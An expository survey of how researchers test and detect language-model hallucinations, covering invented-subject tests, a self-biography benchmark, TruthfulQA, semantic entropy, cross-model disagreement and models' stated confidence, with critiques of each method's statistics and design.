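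For HalluLens, Bang and colleagues made up names by recombining parts of the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and by having language models invent businesses, products and events. They then counted how often a model treated the invented thing as real. This tests how readily a model admits ignorance and requires no factual knowledge.

Fan and colleagues compared invented things with obscure real ones in a separate set of 350 short questions. Half of the art and research questions were about real but little-known works, such as a painting by an artist with a local gallery or a paper with six citations. The other half used the same templates with made-up titles. The remaining questions, on geography, history and science, asked about extremely obscure or invented facts.

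Models abstained more often on the made-up works and gave more wrong answers about the little-known real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while a little-known one leaves a faint trace that prompts a guess. They note that Bang and colleagues also found that models could recognise many names as invented. If this explanation is right, a model that reliably abstains on questions about a made-up painter may still fabricate details about a little-known real one.

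There are other possible explanations. A model could reject the made-up names because of their style. The invented artwork "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" and Mount Everbriar, from the geography questions, both sound like something a language model would invent. The questions about real works also ask for details such as a painting's dimensions or a paper's digital identifier. Training data may well contain a work's title many times without ever giving these details, so a model could recognise the work but lack the fact. Each group has only 50 questions, so a rate near 50% has a margin of about 14 points either way.

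Reasoning had no consistent effect in this experiment. GPT-5.2 abstained more often when it reasoned before answering, especially on the little-known works, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern.

A tester can check whether models react to the style of a name by varying how believable the names are. One test uses 200 made-up microbe names, graded by plausibility. The correct response is the same for all of them, since none of the microbes exists. If a model declines to describe microbes with absurd names but describes those with believable ones, it is responding to how the name looks. If it declines equally often for both, style is less likely to explain its answers, although the model may just be cautious about all microbes.

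A test that contains only invented names cannot detect this kind of general caution, because a model that always refuses gets a perfect score. The remedy is to include real names of similar obscurity. Here are two invented models, each with 100 names of both kinds:

| Model | Invented names refused | Real names refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Q | 80 | 20 | 60 |

P looks better on the invented names alone, but it refuses almost everything. Q makes more mistakes on the invented names but is much better at telling them from real ones. The comparison works only if the real and invented names look alike. A developer who trains a model on such a test may also teach it to recognise how the test invents names.

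Even a well-balanced test that uses invented subjects leaves out most facts absent from the corpus. Users seldom ask about things that do not exist. They more often ask for a detail that the corpus never mentions about a real person, place or product, and the familiar name gives the model no cue to refuse.

### Facts that one person can check

A private person is usually the best available judge of facts about themselves. In *MonperrusBench*, software researcher Martin Monperrus (2026) sent each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in its reply. A good reply would contain only true statements about him or state that the model had no information.

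His full table lists 33 models, which he queried between April 2025 and February 2026. Thirteen, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no false statements. Grok 4 made nine, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. The false statements included a wrong year of birth, a doctorate from the wrong university, awards he never won and an interest in photography. Many were close to the truth. For example, five models each gave him a different research group with a plausible name and abbreviation.

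The difference between the two tasks can explain why GPT-5 had a clean result here but an 81% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. A model asked for the heating value of coal coke must either give a number or abstain. A request for a biography is more open, so a cautious model can easily avoid errors by writing about what it knows and leaving out the rest. GPT-5 also advised the reader to check other sources. It could still invent Monperrus's year of birth if asked for it directly.

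The count of false statements also does not account for reply length. The longest reply was eight times as long as the shortest, which came from GPT-5 nano, one of the models with no errors. A rate per statement, such as FActScore, would show whether the short replies were more accurate or just contained fewer claims.

One biography per model is also a very small sample. A model that makes a mistake in 30% of its biographies would still produce one without errors 70% of the time. Differences between models on this test could easily reverse if the biography were about another person or the prompt were worded differently. The results already follow no clear order of ability, since Gemini 3 Pro made four errors and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash made none.

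Monperrus describes the ground truth as perfect, and he knows better than anyone where he studied, but he also decided what counted as an error. He marked one model wrong for crediting him with a software tool that his former students had written without him, a claim another judge might have accepted. He also reports eight errors for GPT-4 in his text but seven in his table. These problems are small, but a second judge who did not know which model had written each biography would have reduced them.

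He also argues that the test represents questions about average people because he is not widely known. That is doubtful, since most of the errors he lists concern his degrees, employers, awards and software, all of which an academic's career leaves on public record. Questions about someone with no publications would better test facts absent from the training data. *MonperrusBench* mainly tests rare facts about a documented person, and its judge is unusually well informed.

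Monperrus also tried to automate the marking. He gave five models a list of all the errors he had found and asked them to pick out those present in each biography. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 score of 0.93, while GPT-4o mini reached 0.29. This makes it easy to check new biographies for the same errors, but Monperrus would still have to read them to find any that are not on the list.

A larger test could recruit many people and ask models about things they had never made public, such as the name of a childhood pet. A tester could mark most of the replies without knowing the truth, because any specific name would be a fabrication, even if it was right by chance. The participants would only need to identify the lucky guesses. The questions could be reused only while the answers stayed secret. Monperrus's report now gives his real year of birth and details of his doctorate beside the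 false versions, and future models may train on it.

### Answers that follow from other facts

Some answers appear nowhere but follow from facts that a tester can look up. *CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) contains 3,300 questions and claims of this sort about little-known people, places and things. Each combines facts from Wikidata with common-sense knowledge that people rarely write down. For example, to judge whether a mayor who died in 1868 could have owned a television, a model must recall roughly when the mayor lived and know that television came later. The right response is either a soundly reasoned answer or an admission that the model does not know the mayor's dates.

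Toroghi and colleagues found that even OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, made many reasoning errors and fabrications on these questions. This suggests that a model's common sense about famous subjects does not fully carry over to obscure ones.

But the drop in accuracy could come from recall alone. Suppose a model always reasons correctly and, when it cannot recall the dates, guesses yes or no and is right half the time. If it recalls the dates for 96% of famous people, it answers 98% of the questions about them correctly. If it recalls them for 40% of obscure people, it still gets 70% right. The score falls by 28 points although the reasoning has not changed, and the 70% overstates how often the model knew the dates.

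A tester can separate the two causes by stating the dates in the question. If accuracy rises to its level for famous people, the model's problem was recall. Yang and colleagues did something similar by counting only questions for which a model knew both underlying facts.

*CoLoTa* takes its facts from Wikidata, so it covers only subjects with an entry there. Arithmetic has no such limit, since a program can produce any number of long multiplications with their answers. But a wrong multiplication is a reasoning error, which Fan and colleagues exclude from their definition of hallucination. Good arithmetic results are therefore weak evidence that a model will answer "I don't know" when asked for a birthday it hasn't learned.

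### Questions with a popular false answer

An older test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), covers topics on which the corpus contains plenty of text, much of it wrong. It has 817 questions that some people answer incorrectly because of a common misconception. One asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, but many people believe it causes arthritis. For about half of the set, Lin and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong, so GPT-3's low score is partly a result of this selection.

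A response counts as truthful if it avoids false statements, so "I have no comment" passes. Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness separately. In their original 2021 experiments, the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions and people on 94%. The largest models were generally the least truthful, probably because they had learned the popular false answers better. Larger models usually do better on ordinary factual recall.

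*TruthfulQA* became a standard test of hallucination. Bang and colleagues criticise this use because a model that repeats a widespread myth agrees with its training data, so by their definition it does not hallucinate, even though its answer is false. More training text about the subject of a myth can make this kind of error more likely, while more text about a rare fact usually helps. The questions have also been public since 2021, so a recent model may have learned the expected answers.

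The six kinds of question differ in where their ground truth comes from and in what most limits their results:

| Kind of question | Ground truth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure but documented fact | A professional publication | Testers select for difficulty, and nobody knows how often the corpus states the answer |
| Long answer with citations | The cited source, as read by an automated judge | A true statement with a faulty citation counts as an error |
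| Invented subject | Nothing of that name exists | A model can pass by refusing unusual names or by refusing everything |
| Private fact | The person concerned | Samples are tiny, and publishing the answers spoils the test |
| Derivable answer | Recorded facts and a rule or calculation | The score does not separate failed recall from faulty reasoning |
| Popular misconception | Reliable sources that correct it | The corpus does contain an answer, often a false one |

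## Asking again and comparing answers across models

When a model invents a birthday, asking the same question again usually reveals how improbable that date was, which the date alone does not show. Chatbots normally choose each token at random, favouring the more probable ones, so their answers can differ from one attempt to the next. If the model has learned a well-supported answer, that answer has most of the probability and appears repeatedly. If the model has learned only what kind of answer would fit, the probability is spread over many candidates. For example, if 365 dates are equally likely, ten answers will all be different 88% of the time.

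The two-answer check in OpenAI's open-rubric experiment used this tendency in the simplest way. Other methods draw more samples, compare meanings instead of wording, or ask several models. They need neither the training corpus nor the correct answer, so people can apply them to facts that nobody has documented. But a model can invent the same answer every time, and models trained on similar text may all invent it.

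### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published the best-known version of this idea in *Nature*. Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of a model's repeated answers to one question are spread. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the question to the model ten times at a temperature of 1. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Close to 0, the model almost always takes the most likely token.
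2. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers go into one group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true unless the other were true as well. Another language model judges this with the question in view, since "Paris" on its own makes no claim.
3. For each group *c*, estimate *p*(*c*), the probability that the model gives an answer with that meaning. The simplest estimate is the group's share of the ten answers.
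4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*), where the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose a model is asked where the invented poet Lena Corti was born and answers Florence five times, Siena three times and Pisa twice. Then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03

H is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. If all ten answers name Florence, they form a single group with a probability of 1, and H is 0. If all ten differ, H is ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest value possible with ten samples. Even when H is 0, the model may sometimes give a different answer, because an answer with a probability of 90% appears in all ten samples about 35% of the time.

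Without the grouping step, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" would count as three different answers, and a model that had learned the fact well would look uncertain. But grouping can also introduce mistakes. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted an error.

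If a developer reveals the token probabilities, one can add these up within each group instead of counting answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well, so the method also suits commercial models that return only text. The method requires a lot of computation because, besides the ten answers, it can take up to 90 entailment checks. The program compares each new answer in both directions with one member of every existing group.

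### How well it separates right answers from wrong ones

The 2024 study tested six open models from 2023, drawn from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. It used 400 questions from each of five sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (written from Wikipedia passages), NQ-Open (real Google searches), BioASQ (life sciences) and SVAMP (elementary-school mathematics). The models saw the questions but not the passages that contain the answers.

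Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy computed from the wording alone averaged 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true averaged 0.698.

These figures count every wrong answer as an error, including some that semantic entropy cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean almost the opposite, an error that persists through every rewording.

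Longer texts need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography GPT-4 wrote into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. They tested this on 150 claims about 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but no extensive biography online. The method ranked true and false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

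On newer models the results vary with the questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports these AUROCs for semantic entropy on three small open models:

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The Llama and Qwen models got fewer than a quarter of the medical questions right. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) shows a similar spread. For one model, the counting version ranged from 0.53 on math word problems to 0.76 on TriviaQA.

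Results on rare facts are worse. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested a method closely related to semantic entropy on SimpleQA. Its AUROC was 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since replaced by newer models. This may be partly because SimpleQA leaves out questions that OpenAI's models answered correctly every time, and those correct answers are the easiest to identify with a consistency check.

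SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is an earlier method for longer responses. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes it as generating several responses from one model and comparing them without an external database. Details that the other responses contradict or leave out are suspect. The comparison can use word overlap, similarity of meaning, or a model trained to spot contradictions. SelfCheckGPT's test set consists of biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, so its published results provide little evidence of how well it works for people without one.

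*BEACON* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.58 for methods modelled on SelfCheckGPT and 0.60 for semantic entropy, against 0.82 for its own detector, which combines 31 signals. The low figures may partly reflect poor tuning, because researchers who propose a new detector have little reason to tune the older ones they compare it with.

### Answers that are false every time

Repeated sampling cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. The paper compares how well semantic entropy detects these errors and errors that vary between samples, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and questions from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ.

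| Wrong answers in the test | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Errors that vary between samples | 0.82–0.92 |
| Errors that are the same in every sample | 0.36–0.54 |

The second row follows almost directly from the definition. If every sample agrees, the entropy is 0, so these wrong answers get the best possible score. Any right answer with even one disagreeing sample scores as less reliable, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5.

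Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors and errors that varied between samples in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, the number of varying errors fell sharply, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer errors, but resampling misses a greater share of them. These counts depend on the sampling settings. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which favours the most likely answer, and a wrong answer with a probability of 95% per sample would still count as self-consistent 46% of the time.

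Tan and colleagues do not establish the causes, but they suggest widespread misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training. A misconception, such as the belief that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, produces a stable error because the model has learned it in the same way as a fact.

A model can also give the same answer every time without having learned it, if one guess is much more likely than the rest. Asked for the country of birth of an unknown person with an Italian surname, it may always say Italy. If 90% of the people in the test were born there, 10% of its answers are wrong, even though the entropy of its repeated answers is 0 for every person. Birthdays have no such default guess, so repeated sampling should expose invented birthdays, page numbers and measurements much better than invented nationalities or answers to yes-or-no questions.

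Training that makes a model more helpful can narrow the variation further. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked a chat model each of the 790 questions in a version of *TruthfulQA* ten times. Comparing the answers by pairs of adjacent words put all ten in one group on 40% of the questions, and a looser measure of similarity did so on 79%. These percentages include right answers as well as wrong ones, so they are not error rates. On those questions, semantic entropy is always 0, and its AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5.

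To find the cause, Liu compared versions of the same model before and after this training. Qwen3-14B's answers all fell into a single group on 1.0% of questions before the training and on 28.5% after it. In another model, most of the narrowing came from direct preference optimization, a stage that trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the one that raters preferred. The effect depends heavily on how the developer trains the model, since one model that went through the same kind of stage had a rate of 0.5%. Liu is a single independent researcher and tested models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to leading chatbots.

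Rewording a question between samples can expose some errors that repeating it verbatim does not. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that made the same mistake on a medical multiple-choice question. When the researchers shuffled the options, the chat version kept choosing the same wrong answer, while the version without chat training did not. Rewording therefore catches errors that depend on how someone asks, but a firmly learned misconception or a strong default guess should persist.

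### Bringing in other models

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated how well any detector could identify errors using only one model's repeated answers. They trained a small neural network to predict errors from the table of entailment scores between those answers. On TriviaQA and SQuAD, the best existing formulas performed almost as well as this network. A better formula would therefore add little, and any large improvement has to come from new information, such as a second model's answers.

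The method that MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* reported in March 2026 is the work of Hamidieh and colleagues. It starts from a measure of similarity between two answers, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same meaning, and computes three quantities:

- within-model disagreement = 1 − average similarity between two answers from the model under test
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between an answer from that model and an answer from another model
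- between-model disagreement = total uncertainty − within-model disagreement

Hamidieh and colleagues describe the total as the sum of the other two. The within-model part cancels in the sum, so the total depends only on how well the tested model's answers match the other models' answers. The next table applies the formulas to answers about where Lena Corti was born. The correct answer is Florence, and two answers count as similar only if they name the same city.

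| Tested model | Other models | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Florence | Always Florence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half Florence, half Siena | Half Florence, half Siena | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always Siena | One-fifth Siena, the rest other cities | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always Siena | Always Siena | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Florence | One-fifth Florence, the rest other cities | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

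In the third row, comparing models reveals an error that repetition alone would miss. In the fourth, all the models make the same error, so the scores match those for the right answer in the first row. In the last row, the tested model recalls a fact that most of the others have not learned, so its correct answer looks as doubtful as the invented one in the third row.

The main experiments used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks that included trivia, questions about documents, mathematics, translation and summaries. Taking two answers from each model instead of ten from one kept the number of samples the same. Averaged over the models, total uncertainty had a higher AUROC than within-model disagreement on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several documents), 0.14 on CoQA (questions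 asked in conversation) and 0.13 on translation from German. The gains were small on TruthfulQA and mathematics. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Hamidieh and colleagues also looked at the 5% of answers that varied least when the same model was asked again. Among these, the wrong answers still differed more from other models' answers than the right ones did, so comparing across models finds some errors that a model repeats every time.

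But the method worked best on tasks where the models succeeded on the same questions. It worked less well where each model could answer questions that the others could not, because the others' wrong answers made the right one look doubtful. This is a serious weakness for rare facts, because if a corpus states a fact only once or twice, perhaps only one of five models can recall it.

Xue and colleagues use a second model more sparingly. They first sample ten answers from the model under test and compute the average disagreement between them. If the disagreement is below a lower threshold, they accept the answer, and if it is above an upper threshold, they reject it. They sample ten answers from the second model, called the verifier, only when the disagreement falls between the two thresholds, and then decide by how well the two sets of answers match.

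The experiments covered 20 pairs of models on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, the largest gain in AUROC averaged about 0.10 on TriviaQA and SQuAD and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Consulting the verifier on 72–87% of the questions was enough to get 95% of that gain. Even a verifier weaker than the tested model helped, as long as it did not decide too many cases.

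The two-stage design saves computing time by accepting very consistent answers without further checks, so an error that a model repeats every time never reaches the verifier. Hamidieh and colleagues criticise this choice because their results show that comparing answers with other models is most informative when a model's own answers mostly agree. The thresholds are adjustable, and anyone worried about repeated errors could send every answer to the verifier, which would take more computing time.

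### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they rarely give the same wrong answer. For example, two models that always answer and each independently recall 30% of a set of rare facts will both be right on 9% of the questions and both be wrong on 49%. If they give the same wrong answer in 1% of the cases where both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right 95% of the time. If they do so in half of those cases, it is right only 27% of the time. Models that share training text may also recall the same facts, which makes agreement more informative. If both recalled exactly the same 30%, the 27% would rise to 46%.

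Estimates of how often models share errors vary widely. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time and found that Llama 3.1 70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of them. This is encouraging, but the Llama model is five times as large and could have known many of the answers. Comparing two models that lack the same knowledge would be a harder test.

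Models often make the same errors on multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Multiple-choice tests exaggerate the problem because they offer few wrong answers and test writers make some of them tempting. With three wrong options, even two models guessing at random would pick the same one in a third of the cases where both were wrong.

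*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found agreement above that level, especially between models from the same developer or of similar size. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. This supports Hamidieh's advice in MIT News to compare models from different companies. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers, so the answers of today's best chatbots may be less independent than those of weaker models.

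When nearly all models choose the same wrong answer, it can also mean that the test is at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option that was marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

Different models' free-form inventions also overlap, and how much depends on what they are inventing. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied references to non-existent software in code written in Rust, a language whose packages are called crates. Of the invented module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented items. A module name has to sound like what the module does, so several models can produce the same plausible name without having seen it. The study itself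 suggests that gaps in the training data are the reason.

*HalluScore* (2026) measured only whether models fail on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer. The failures of two Qwen models overlapped by 69.8%, while GPT-5's overlapped with those of most other models by less than 35%. If models fail on the same question but give different answers, their disagreement helps a cross-model check expose the errors.

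### The same question on different days

Most of these experiments took many samples in quick succession under controlled settings. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact looked at chatbots as the public uses them. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded repeated responses to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

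One of Full Fact's five criteria was consistency, meaning that a model gives materially the same answer over time and under different wordings. Full Fact found clear failures in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The models answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive topics. Recurring weaknesses included presenting outdated information as current and rules for one part of the United Kingdom as applying everywhere.

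An answer that changes overnight is a useful warning, but it differs from semantic entropy because the developer may have updated the model, a web search may have returned different pages, or the facts may have changed. A chatbot that gives the same outdated figure every day still passes a consistency check. Full Fact could recognise such errors because it had written benchmark answers from public sources, which nobody can do for an undocumented fact.

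### Beyond trivia

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from facts that are easy to look up. The main results of Farquhar, Tan, Xue and their colleagues rely on such facts, as do nearly all the tasks in the MIT study. Liu's main test covers popular misconceptions, and Full Fact's questions concern public matters. The SimpleQA results and the GPT-4 biographies cover rarer facts, but these still have documented answers. By contrast, no corpus could contain a true description of the invented Rust modules.

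Questions about private facts, such as the name of a childhood pet, would directly test how often fabricated answers pass the consistency check. A tester could ask each question ten times and measure the share of questions for which all ten answers gave the same name. AUROC would be of little use here because there would be hardly any right answers to compare with the fabricated ones.

References to academic papers come closer to this than trivia does, because a model can invent a paper that does not exist. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercially available models for references in four fields, put each request to them three times, and looked for the resulting 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases. Both kinds of repetition were informative:

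| How often a reference appeared | Share that matched a real paper |
|---|---|
| In one of three attempts by the same model | 28.6% |
| In two or three attempts by the same model | 88.9% |
| From one model only | 16.5% |
| From two models | 87.4% |
| From three or more models | 95.6% |

(Naser also gives 91.8% for three models, which is compatible with the last row if it refers to exactly three.)

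About 11% of the references that a model repeated had no match, but the rate of repeated fabrications is probably lower. Naser's matching rule was strict, and 58% of all the unmatched citations closely resembled a real paper. When he had a model with web search check 75 citations of this kind, it classified 71 as genuine. Many of the unmatched citations were therefore real papers with a mistake in the title, authors or year. The low percentages in the table are probably too low for the same reason.

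Repetition also favours famous papers. The typical real paper that the models cited had several hundred citations or more, while a typical paper in these fields has between 50 and 100. At least 28.6% of the references that appeared in only one of three attempts were real, so discarding them all would mean losing real papers. The test cannot distinguish an obscure paper that a model cited in only one attempt from an invented one.

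## Asking the model how confident it is

Repeated sampling requires several answers to every question. A confidence measure that needs only one answer would take less compute and would also apply to an obscure paper that a model cites only once. Researchers obtain such a measure in three ways, and people often call all three "the model's confidence". Suppose a user asks a model where the invented poet Lena Corti was born, and it answers "Siena".

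| Measure | How to obtain it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Multiply the probabilities the model gave to the pieces of its answer, "Si" and "ena" | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Self-judged truth, or P(True) | Show the model the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability of "True" | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a percentage or a phrase and read the reply | "95%" |

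Token probability measures how likely the model was to produce these exact words, so it is lower when the model might also have worded the same answer differently, for example as "Siena, Italy". P(True) avoids this problem because there are only two possible replies. Stated confidence is ordinary generated text, which training can change like any other phrase, so the 95% may not match either of the other values.

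The first two measures require access to the model's probabilities. Mason and Anand note in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) that early commercial interfaces such as GPT-3's exposed these probabilities, while current frontier models typically return only text. Most chatbot users can therefore only ask the model how confident it is.

### Self-judged truth

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They first found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if each option had a letter, so that one token stood for each answer. P(True) turns an open question into this kind of choice by having the model write an answer, then choose between "true" and "false".

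"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and predicting the last word of a passage. Each model estimated P(True), the probability that its own answer was correct. Larger models judged their answers better. With 20 worked examples in its prompt, the largest model was more accurate on answers to which it gave a P(True) above 0.5 than on all its answers. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved AUROC, which measures how well P(True) separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The models also tended to find their own answers plausible, and they judged an answer better after seeing several of their other attempts at the same question.

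Most of these models had no chat training, and the few that did looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Models that learned to do this on trivia questions could partly predict their success at mathematics and code, but their predictions were poorly calibrated on those tasks.

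Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared all three measures on 11 models, most of them open. These are the averages for SciQ's science questions and for PopQA, which includes many little-read subjects:

| Measure | SciQ calibration error | SciQ AUROC | PopQA calibration error | PopQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
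| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

On PopQA, stated confidence was off by 61 percentage points on average. Token probability was also far off in scale but ranked the answers well, which may be partly because it reflects how easy each question is. Xia and colleagues simulated a score based only on each question's difficulty, regardless of the answer, and it was almost perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.83.

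### Near-constant confidence in small models

A model's stated confidence is useless if it hardly varies. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple provides to app developers and that runs on the user's device. On 2,900 trivia and general-knowledge questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8%. The expected calibration error was 70 points, which implies that only about 29% of its answers were right. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.471). Three other models of similar size had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, so Apple's training does not explain the failure.

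Other features of a single answer did not help much either. A classifier using 15 features visible to the user, including length, hedging and stated confidence, separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55. Comparing five sampled answers worked better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on open trivia questions, compared with 0.53 for stated confidence.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the same pattern in chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. When a simple prompt asked for their confidence as a percentage, they gave a number close to the maximum more than 90% of the time.

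### Higher confidence in fabrications?

Mason and Anand report that stated confidence did worse than chance at separating correct answers from fabrications in four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.28 to 0.36, which would mean that a fabrication had higher confidence than a correct answer roughly two times in three. They conclude that models are most confident when they fabricate.

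That conclusion depends on the 200 questions used. Half have known answers: 80 are ordinary questions about geography, science, history and mathematics, and 20 are about odd truths, such as the cube shape of wombat droppings. The other half have no answer, with 25 questions each about made-up people and papers, made-up historical events, made-up citations, and future, private or impossible matters. The set has no category of rare facts, so the correctness of the answers varies with the kind of question. If a model's stated confidence is higher for made-up treaties than for wombats, for whatever reason, the AUROC falls.

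In the published method, AUROC compares questions that have answers with questions that don't, rather than correct answers with fabrications. Before any checking, 75.8% of the 800 responses were acceptable (a correct answer or a proper abstention). Even if the models answered all 400 answerable questions correctly, they must have responded properly to at least 206 of the 400 unanswerable ones. A model that is 95% sure a treaty never existed is right, but its high confidence would lower the AUROC. The paper's introduction describes a comparison of correct answers with fabrications, which would avoid this problem. The paper quotes the question "How confident are you in this answer?", but the description of the method omits how the replies were converted into scores.

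Pandey and colleagues found AUROCs near 0.5 for models of similar size on ordinary questions, so the invented subjects probably account for much of the further drop to about 0.3. The result is still a reason for caution with questions about things that do not exist, but it is less clear whether it extends to real but rare facts. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones, but Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often on made-up works than on little-known real ones.

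Mason and Anand recommend token entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Its AUROC was 0.757 on the same questions and ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 on five other models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. It failed on citations, where the models had lower entropy when writing invented references than real ones. References have a predictable format, so a model can complete one fluently without having learned of such a paper.

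### Better results in larger models

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for an answer and a confidence in the same response. On 99 TriviaQA questions, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. Comparing the answer with three further samples gave lower AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the models repeated some errors every time. The ranking of the two methods was reversed for Apple's model.

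The sample is very small, since DeepSeek made nine errors and Claude eight. Moving one of DeepSeek's errors from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by about 0.11. Meyer and colleagues also report a "P(True)", but they had no access to token probabilities. They obtained it by asking for a number in a second request, so it is a stated confidence given after the answer.

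Their check of the reference answers shows how easily faulty grading can make a model look overconfident. Automatic grading marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers to the original 100 questions wrong. Four of those answers were right, and a fifth question, about the origin of French fries, had no agreed answer. In one case, the reference answer listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. These corrections raised accuracy from 86% to 90.9%. A model with an average confidence of 91% would look five points overconfident under the original grading and almost perfectly calibrated after the corrections. However, the researchers inspected only the answers marked wrong, so they could not find wrong answers marked right, and their corrections could only raise accuracy.

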